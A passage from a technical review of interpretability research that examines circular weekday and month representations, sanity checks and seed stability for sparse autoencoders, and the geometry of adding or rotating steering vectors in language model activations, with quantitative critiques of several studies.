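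The distances between emotions in the activation picture had a correlation of 0.92 with those in a picture made from the ratings. In a control using six arbitrary concepts, the correlation was 0.71, so 0.92 is less remarkable than it looks. The match with human judgements of how positive and how energetic each emotion is, at 0.93, is harder to explain as an artefact of the method.

Steering changed the ratings as intended, and steering towards sadness also raised anger. This supports a causal role for the emotion directions. But the experimenters steered by adding straight vectors, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the curved surface.

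### How the weekday circle earned belief

Engels and colleagues began without labels, grouping the dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the reconstructions. In GPT-2 small, one group showed the weekdays in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century.

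Seven unrelated vectors, one for each weekday, would appear in calendar order in a random plane, in either direction, once in 360 cases. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. Choosing the clearest of several planes makes these results a few times more likely, which matters for the weekdays, but the months would still be very unlikely to appear in order by chance.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. For each layer, they kept the top five principal components of the activations on the day or month token and fitted a linear probe from these to positions on a circle. To change Monday to Friday, they set the position on the circle to Friday's and replaced the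 rest of the activation with its average over all prompts.

In the early layers, changing these two numbers moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The probe's good fit alone would not have been enough to show a circle. If the weekdays were seven unrelated, equally spaced clusters, five components could still reproduce about five-sixths of the variance of a circle with the days in any order. The stronger evidence is that the circle also appeared without labels, and that the intervention still worked in the plane found with the sparse autoencoder. At layer 8 of Mistral, intervening in that plane shifted the average difference between the old and new answers' scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for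 the plane fitted directly at that layer.

GPT-2 shows why the intervention was necessary. It has the circles, but it answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

The intervention shows that the plane encodes the day, but not that the model finds the answer by rotating around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solves "six months after August" by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but at that position Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an addition prompt, the model often answered 14 and never answered with a month. The circle represents the input month and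 later the answer, but a different mechanism does the addition.

The model also appears not to use the space between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the point by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move along a time-of-day direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

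In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the activations for the seven days of the week and found that moving along it changed the model's answers smoothly. They intervened near the output. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, the behaviour changed in steps, barely shifting near each day and shifting rapidly in between. The seven points do have a circular arrangement, but the curve joining them came from the fitting procedure.

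### Circles and curves from word statistics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why such shapes are common. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur near each other depends mostly on the time between them. The inner products of simple word vectors match these statistics, as in the account of word hierarchies, so the similarity of two months' vectors also depends mostly on the time between them. The principal components are then approximately sines and cosines, as with smoothly varying data.

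If the similarity falls exponentially with separation, the variance of the nth sine–cosine pair is proportional to

1 / (1 + π²n²σ²)

where σ sets how slowly it falls. The first pair goes around once a year and has the most variance, so the top two components show a circle. For historical years, which do not repeat, the same reasoning gives an open curve. The slow waves also make it easy for a linear probe to recover dates or map coordinates. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a sphere for objects in the night sky, which matches a shape found in language models.

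The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues took statistics on how often 25,000 words occur together and deleted the counts for pairs of months, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" occur more often with winter months, so the counts between months and other words also reflect the order of the calendar.

On this account the circle is learned, since random vectors would not put the months in order. But a model can learn it without calculating with dates, because a table of fixed word vectors has the same circle. The theory's proofs cover such word vectors, although its predictions also match the activations of larger models. The interventions on Mistral show that a model can use the circle even if it has a statistical origin.

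The fitted maps need the same caution. Nearby places tend to be mentioned in the same texts, so a map can also be fitted to word vectors trained only on co-occurrence. Comparing that map with the language model's would show how much the model adds to the word statistics.

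## What sparse autoencoders show beyond random dictionaries

Researchers judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well it reconstructs activations, whether its features have clear meanings, and whether editing those features changes the model's behavior as intended. A partly random dictionary can also do well on these tests, because among tens of thousands of directions, some overlap enough with almost any target to be useful.

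### What random vectors reconstruct

Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, and a typical SAE for it has 73,728 dictionary vectors. If these vectors are random, the best match for any given target direction has a cosine of about 0.10, by the rule for the largest of many cosines. That vector alone captures only 1% of the target's squared length, but an SAE may use 160 vectors at once, and their contributions add up.

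Suppose we take an activation, subtract the mean, and pick the 160 random vectors with the highest cosines. Their squared cosines add up to S ≈ 0.69. If we weight each vector by its cosine and add them, the parts along the activation reinforce each other, while the perpendicular parts behave like noise. With the best overall scale, the sum captures a fraction

S / (1 + S)

of the activation's squared length, which is 41%.

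Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured almost the same figure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. When they fixed an SAE's dictionary at isotropic random directions and trained the rest, the SAE explained 43% of the variance. For Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 30% and they measured 27%. Geometry therefore accounts for nearly all the variance these random dictionaries explain. Fully trained SAEs explained 85% and 80% respectively, so reconstruction separates learned dictionaries from fully random ones.

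A large dictionary also helps detect concepts. If two groups of activations are 5 standard deviations apart in 2,304 dimensions, a typical random direction classifies about 52% of points correctly, while the best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 60%.

### A test with known features

For real activations, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with a dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore created artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 feature vectors from a random set of 3,200. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 dictionary vectors and about 20 active at a time:

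- *TopK* keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths for each activation.
- *BatchTopK* fixes only the average number across a batch of activations.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each feature.
- *Matryoshka* trains nested dictionaries, so that a small part of the dictionary also has to work alone.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for instance, had dictionary vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a second test, some features were common and others very rare, as researchers find in practice. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

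The best match among 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.40, so a cosine above 0.8 is good evidence that an SAE found a feature. Explained variance is much less informative. In the test with equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful SAE types explained about 67% of the variance, compared with about 60% from the formula for a random dictionary.

The test is also hard. With 20 active features, the largest false reading is about 1.8, while a true reading is about 1, so an encoder that used the true feature vectors as its probes could not reliably tell which features were active. This difficulty makes TopK's success more impressive, but it also makes the other types' failure weaker evidence about data in which fewer features are active at once.

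*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly with the wrong vectors in the simplest case, where all activations lie along one direction v. Let u be perpendicular to v. The vectors 0.1v + 0.995u and 0.1v − 0.995u each have a cosine of only 0.1 with v, but five times their sum is exactly v. A second SAE can do the same by replacing u with a direction perpendicular to both v and u. Its vectors then have cosines of only 0.01 with those of the first SAE, although both SAEs reconstruct the data without error.

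### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines on real activations. A *Frozen Decoder* keeps the dictionary vectors at random values while training the encoder, which determines when each one is active. A *Frozen Encoder* keeps the encoder vectors at random values while training the dictionary. A *Soft-Frozen Decoder* lets each dictionary vector move, as long as its cosine with its random starting value stays at or above 0.8.

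One test measured how well the single best feature classified texts by properties such as sentiment or language. Another measured causal editing, in which a successful edit changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features active on average.

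| SAE | Explained variance | Best single feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen Encoder, isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), classification (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The classification score is from the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder, while the editing and interpretability scores are from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The paper's main text gives the interpretability score as 0.88 instead of 0.87.

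Trained SAEs usually did better than random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for classification and 20 for editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the two were equal.

The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is barely above that. On Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE scored 0.53 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.52. Both are close to 0.5, so their similarity is not evidence that random dictionaries edit well.

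The Frozen Decoder's classification score can also be explained by its trained encoder, because the test uses the feature's strength, which depends on the encoder. As with representation and probe vectors, a feature can have a random writing direction and still read something meaningful. Interpretability scores also depend on the encoder. One language model describes a feature from the texts on which it is most active, and another uses the description to predict where else it is active. The Frozen Encoder is the better control for both tests because its reading vectors are not trained. Its classification score was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50, and only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

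### How random is the soft-frozen baseline?

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the strongest baseline, but it is less random than its name suggests. Let w be a dictionary vector's random starting value and f a feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The vector

0.8w + 0.6f

also has length 1 and satisfies the constraint, since its cosine with w is 0.8. Its cosine with f is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, random cosines have a standard deviation of 1/48, so 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations above chance. If training uses the starting vector that happens to lie closest to f, with a cosine of 0.10, the limit rises to 0.68. Several vectors can also share the work. Five vectors that each have a cosine of 0.6 with f, and are otherwise unrelated, add up to a vector with a cosine of 0.86.

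Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline cannot learn arbitrary features. They calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within the permitted region of any of the 73,728 vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct for dictionary vectors pointing exactly along the feature, but it doesn't rule out vectors that have a cosine of 0.6 with it.

With a tighter limit, a minimum cosine of 0.95, the classification score was 0.64 and the editing score 0.68, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 at the original limit. Even then, a dictionary vector can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a chosen feature, which is 15 standard deviations above chance. The SAE could therefore still have learned something about directions, so the result shows only that these tests tolerate inaccurate dictionary vectors.

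Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure. This advice holds even though the baselines are not fully random, as long as readers know which part of each one was free to learn.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

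Researchers can also randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained model with three randomised versions:

- the model at the start of its training
- a version with all weights replaced by Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
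- a version with the same replacement, except that it kept the trained token embeddings.

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent embedding.

Interpretability was measured by asking a language model whether highlighted tokens in a text fitted the feature's description. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from randomised models scored close to those from trained ones. The control, which lacked consistent token identities, scored near chance. High scores therefore require consistent token identities but not a trained model.

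Part of the explanation is that a random linear map preserves sparse structure. If an activation is z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, multiplying it by a matrix W gives z₁Wa₁ + … + zₘWaₘ. The strengths zᵢ are unchanged, so they are still sparse, and an SAE trained on the result can still find features that correspond to particular words. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers may make data look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters most in transformers.

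The similarity has exceptions. In Pythia-70M, the randomised versions had lower interpretability scores than the trained model. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers, and SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way most words are.

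Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. It stayed low in the randomised models, where most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features can easily score well with a simple description like "the word 'river'", and the average score doesn't distinguish them from more abstract features. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained transformers than from randomised ones.

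Some defenders of SAEs partly blame the scoring. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the result as valid but thought the automated scoring pipeline partly explained it. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues support the general concern in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, where they found that choices in the pipeline strongly affect interpretability scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them and that the rest were noisier than the field had assumed.

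### Do two training runs find the same features?

If an SAE's features belong to the language model, a second SAE trained from a different random start, or *seed*, should find them again. When researchers look for each vector's closest match in the other run, the chance level is the best cosine in a whole random dictionary:

| Dictionary | Dimensions | Best match by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 73,728 vectors (Gemma-2-2B) | 2,304 | 0.10 |
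| 16,384 vectors (Pythia-160M) | 768 | 0.16 |
| 8,192 vectors (Pythia-70M) | 512 | 0.19 |
| 3,200 vectors (synthetic test) | 100 | 0.40 |

An average best match of 0.40 would therefore be strong evidence of agreement in Gemma and none at all in the synthetic test.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived this chance level more exactly, to within 0.03% of simulated values. For SAEs trained on a small arithmetic transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when agreement between runs was still at chance. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 passes, to a cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. In Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3–4.7 times chance, but this corresponds to a lower cosine, about 0.5, because a dictionary of 1,000 to 10,000 vectors in 1,024 dimensions has a chance level of only 0.10–0.12.

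Liu also found that restarting inactive features during training briefly raised agreement to 0.89, so agreement above chance can come from the training procedure as well as from the data. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise found agreement within 1.5% of chance when reconstruction already appeared to have converged. With longer training, the cosines between matched features rose faster than the overlap in the inputs that activated them.

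The amount of training data matters for the same reason. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, all for Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, an SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of features matched under a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

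Many studies count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this threshold by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no match reached 0.7. Without it, 64% of features in TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M had a match in both other runs when 64 features were active at a time. The share was 56% with 128 active features and 3% with 256.

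The rotation also removes any tendency for both dictionaries to favour the same high-variance directions, so random vectors with matched covariance would be a stricter comparison. But Lim and colleagues have separate evidence that the matches are real. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches.

Estimates of stability vary widely even for one model. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and fewer than 10% of their features had a match above 0.7. Their dictionaries were twice as large, and the training differed in other ways. Lim and colleagues cite 30% shared features for Llama 3 8B. The percentage of stable features therefore depends on the SAE design and training budget as well as the model.

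### What instability means

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that good agreement between runs is achievable. They paired features one-to-one across runs and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, far above the chance level of at most 0.16. They chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to the best attainable value than to a typical one. The average was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent.

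They also prove that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary if both reconstruct the data perfectly, both encoders recover the right strengths, and the data include a sufficiently varied set of examples. For 16 features with 3 active at a time, the theorem requires 940,800 examples. In their experiment with the same number of features, 50,000 examples were enough to recover the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, so the condition is stricter than necessary. For real language models, nobody can check whether the data satisfy it.

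SAE runs can disagree with each other even when they recover the true features well. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, the dictionaries had 160 vectors for 80 true features. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but features from different runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run had several acceptable candidates for the same feature.

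Two runs can also divide up the same region differently. If the data fill a plane evenly, one SAE might represent it with vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with vectors at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both can reconstruct every point with non-negative strengths, but no vector in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any vector in the other.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The dictionary vectors of these unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable features, and the main directions they occupied in one run also accounted for most of the variation among the unstable features' vectors in another.

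This overlap should also be compared with chance. The unstable vectors had an effective rank of about 60% of the width, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to pick out unstable features from their vectors in one run, which worked almost as well in another. The region these vectors occupy is therefore reproducible, even though the individual vectors are not.

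Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions. This held even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. The descriptions of the unstable features mostly concerned surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. These results support a limited defence of SAEs, that the stable features carry most of the useful information.

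Changes to training can also favour stable features. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared weights. The share of active features that matched across seeds under a strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one comparison the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features active, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not test this separately.

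A reproducible feature may still have no effect on the model's output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that up to 77% of the features recovered by a poor SAE, and 9% of those recovered by an excellent one, were causally inert. Some of these inert features had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 to the true feature. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiments, adding a feature's dictionary vector to the activations moved the text towards the feature's described meaning in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

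## What happens when a vector is added to activations

Adding a vector αv to an activation h at one layer leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the vector can affect the output only through what later layers read from the residual stream. The size of this effect depends on the vector's direction and on its length relative to that of h.

### Dilution

Suppose a later neuron takes the inner product of the activation with a fixed unit vector w. Adding a vector of length r to the activation changes the result by r times the cosine of the angle between that vector and w, so the change is r when the two are aligned. If the added vector is random, the change can be positive or negative, and its size is typically r/√d, where d is the dimension of the activation. At d = 4,096, that is r/64.

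Adding a vector of length r to d-dimensional activations changes any d perpendicular unit readouts by amounts whose squares add up to r², whatever the vector's direction. A random vector therefore causes the same total squared change as a vector of equal length aligned with one readout, but spreads it thinly over all d readouts instead of putting it all into one.

Dilution also makes steering less sensitive to noise in the estimated vector. The noise barely changes any particular readout, while the correct component still has its full effect.

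### Why long random vectors disrupt the model

The normalisation before each block removes differences in length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes the version used in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, which rescales every activation to length √d and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. If a long added vector takes up most of that fixed length, the rest of the activation has to shrink.

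A random vector of length kρ is nearly perpendicular to an activation of length ρ, so their sum has length about ρ√(1 + k²). Normalisation therefore multiplies the original content by about 1/√(1 + k²). Before normalisation, the random vector adds noise of typical size kρ/√d to each readout. The table shows these effects at d = 4,096, including how far a feature that makes up 10% of the activation's length stands above the noise.

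| Length of random vector ÷ length of activation | Change of direction | Original content after normalisation | Feature reading ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 99.5% | 64 |
| 1 | 45° | 71% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 72° | 32% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 84° | 10% | 0.6 |

Adding a random vector as long as the activation leaves this feature easy to read, although all readings fall to 71% of their former size and some neurons may drop below their thresholds. If the vector is ten times as long as the activation, the noise is larger than the signal. The added vector also stays in the residual stream. Later blocks receive normalised inputs, so their outputs don't grow to match the vector and have little influence on the stream's direction.

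The norm of activations usually grows from layer to layer, as Vu and Nguyen show for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a vector at the same strength α can therefore overwhelm the activation at an early layer and barely change it at a late one, so α is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the activation's norm.

### Early controls with random vectors

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made each steering vector by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as "Calm" from "Anger". In GPT-2-XL, the anger vector worked at layer 20 when they multiplied it by 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. They estimated that it then determined about 90% of the normalised residual stream. If the vector and the activation were perpendicular, normalisation would shrink the original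 content to about a tenth of its size, or about 1% of the squared length.

The model still wrote fluent text. One likely reason is that Turner and colleagues changed activations at only the first few token positions, so later positions could still attend to unmodified parts of the prompt.

As a control, Turner and colleagues added Gaussian random vectors that matched the length of the unscaled anger vector at each position. These changed the text little. Random vectors ten times as long changed it noticeably but left it about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the anger vector's effects are more targeted.

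Dilution is consistent with that reading, but the ordering does not always hold. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that differences between real activations changed the model's predictions more than isotropic noise did. Turner and colleagues found that a vector of comparable length made from a string of random characters also disrupted the generated text. An isotropic vector is therefore a milder control than an irrelevant vector built from real activations.

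In another experiment, researchers kept only the first n of a "wedding" vector's 1,600 coordinates, set the rest to zero, and added the result to the activations. The number of wedding-related words rose fairly smoothly with n, except on one prompt. Geometry predicts a gradual rise for any vector without a few dominant coordinates. If the vector's length is spread evenly over its coordinates, keeping half of them gives a vector that has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the full vector and moves a readout along the full vector's direction half as far. The researchers had expected the halved vector to point in a very different direction.

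### What newer controls rule out

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models can report where in a prompt someone has injected a concept vector. To check whether models were simply detecting any large disturbance, the study repeated the test with random vectors of matched length, drawing 200 directions for each of three random seeds and discarding none. Qwen named the right position in 0.8% of trials, LLaMA in 6.7% and Gemma in 0%, far less often than with concept vectors. These results rule out a detector that responds only to the size of the disturbance. The random vectors were isotropic, however, so the test doesn't show whether the models would also detect an arbitrary difference between real activations.

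A change in the output is weak evidence by itself. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined which sparse autoencoder features bring out a model's assistant persona, and compared them with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the strength of real features. At the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions visibly changed the output, but none brought out the assistant. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true rate at which random directions bring out the assistant is probably below 2%.

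*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) studied a preference for owls that passes from one model to another during training. Its control for the owl vector was a decoy built by the same procedure but containing no owl signal. The decoy was the difference between two "dolphin" directions, each computed from a different set of prompts. At high strength it broke the model's output without producing owls. If the researchers had measured only whether the output changed, the decoy would have looked effective.

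### Are feature directions special to the model?

Changing an activation often has almost no effect on later layers until the change is large enough, when the effect rises suddenly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used this to test whether models respond differently to features than to arbitrary directions. They rotated activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping the length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the network changed by more than a threshold. They did this for each direction in a pair and for mixtures of the two.

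If later layers respond only to the overall size of a change, after allowing for each direction's own sensitivity, a mixture should need no larger a turn than the pure directions. If they respond to particular features, a mixture should need a larger one, because it aligns only partly with each. Let α₁ and α₂ be the threshold angles for the two pure directions, and α the threshold angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted an exponent p to

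(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

When p = 2, mixtures are as effective as pure directions. A model that stores more features than its d dimensions can't single them all out with p = 2, because the response is a quadratic form with at most d independent directions.

For difference-in-means directions such as gender, sentiment and language, the median p was 2.30 in Gemma-2-9B, and five other models also gave values above 2. The averages for isotropic random directions and for principal components were both 2.03. The strictest control, which matched the covariance and construction of the real vectors by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired activations, gave 2.05. Gradually turning the real directions towards random ones brought p down to 2.

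The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a sine 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure direction does. At p = 2.3, that is only 5% larger. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, which makes it 12–15% larger. There, p fell when the tested directions were slightly wrong, so the true p for language models could be higher. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that searching for directions with a high p turns up some that do not otherwise behave like features, so a high p does not show that a direction is a feature.

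They acknowledge that the insensitivity to small changes could instead come from broad basins of attraction, regions where later layers pull activations back towards typical values. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports such basins around natural activations but not around synthetic ones with a similar distribution. It also reports that steering moves activations from one basin to another, and that switching between languages was more reliable when the strength was adjusted to complete the move than when it was fixed. On this account, a vector can have little effect until it is long enough to cross a boundary between basins, a threshold that the linear dilution argument leaves out.

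### Steering by rotation

Normalisation discards the activation's length, so adding a vector v affects the next block's input only by rotating the activation. If v is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, adding it turns the activation by 45°. Doubling v's length increases the angle to 63°, but going from ten times the activation's length to twenty times only increases it from 84° to 87°. Adding v can never turn the activation past v's direction.

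Vu and Nguyen propose setting the angle directly. They choose a fixed plane containing the feature direction, rotate the part of the activation that lies in that plane, and leave the rest unchanged. This preserves the activation's length and allows any angle. They argue that this limits interference with other features, but a feature whose direction overlaps the plane will still change.

Rotating an activation in a random plane can be a misleading control. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's projection onto a random plane has only about 2.2% of the activation's length, so even a half-turn moves the activation by about 4.4% of its length. A plane chosen for a strong feature can contain much more of the activation, so the same rotation in a random plane may look harmless simply because it moves the activation less.

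In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of angle and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and found that these concepts are encoded mainly in the direction of the activations. Probes on activations scaled to length 1 did nearly as well as probes on the originals, while probes given only the length performed near chance.

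The length of the activations still affected the quality of the text. With every activation rotated to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept vector, stretching the activations to 1.2 times their original length cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 (perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text). The measures of the steered concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information. If an activation starts perpendicular to the concept, turning it to a cosine of 0.7 at fixed length shrinks everything else to 71% of its original size. Stretching the result by a factor of 1.2 brings this back to 86%, while reaching the same cosine by plain addition leaves it at 100%. The extra length may also reduce the damage done by later blocks working from a distorted input. In the usual design, the next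 block normalises its input, so the stretch doesn't change its output, but adding that output to a longer stream changes the stream's direction less. The experiments steered at only one depth, three quarters of the way through each model, so the best length may differ at other depths.

Giving every token the same target angle is also a problem because most tokens have little to do with the concept, and their activations start nearly perpendicular to it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets each token's target in proportion to how strongly its activation already aligns with the concept.

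### Can very different vectors steer in the same way?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's success is not enough to determine which direction represents a concept. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by a small α, to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect under this approximation. Such vectors v₀ make up the *null space* of J, and if it contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

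The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish that J's null space contains a nonzero vector. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension. With far more tokens than dimensions, J can have full rank, in which case its null space contains only v₀ = 0. J also changes with the prompt, and the paper's definition of equivalence covers all prompts, so v₀ would have to lie in the null space for each one.

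As evidence that later layers ignore many directions (a large null space), Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations from 200 prompts had an effective rank of about 60 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116–139 in Qwen2.5-3B. Effective rank measures roughly how many directions the activations vary along. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones later layers ignore. If each prompt supplied one activation, the rank could not have exceeded 200 in any model.

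In their main experiment, they added random unit vectors perpendicular to v and compared the resulting text with text steered by v alone. They scored formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness on 100 prompts. The average Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

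Dilution predicts this without any null space. In Llama, a random unit vector moves a given readout by about 1/64, while v moves a readout aligned with it by v's whole length. In the experiment, v was not scaled to length 1 before the unit vector was added. If v had length 10, the perturbed vector would have a cosine of 0.995 with v, so the two vectors being compared would be nearly identical. The measured difference is also close to sampling noise, since two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution differ by an average of about 0.11 in absolute value.

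With 50 random directions, the average for sentiment was 0.29 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama, above the paper's threshold. In a test across prompt types, differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the higher variance of those classifiers, but Cohen's d is divided by the standard deviation, so higher variance makes it smaller for a given gap between the means.

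An appendix describes a fairer test that used vectors perpendicular to v and of the same length. Adding one of them to Qwen's activations changed the next-token scores by 41 to 118 units, about as much as adding v did (44 to 113), whereas adding a vector in a null space would not have changed them.

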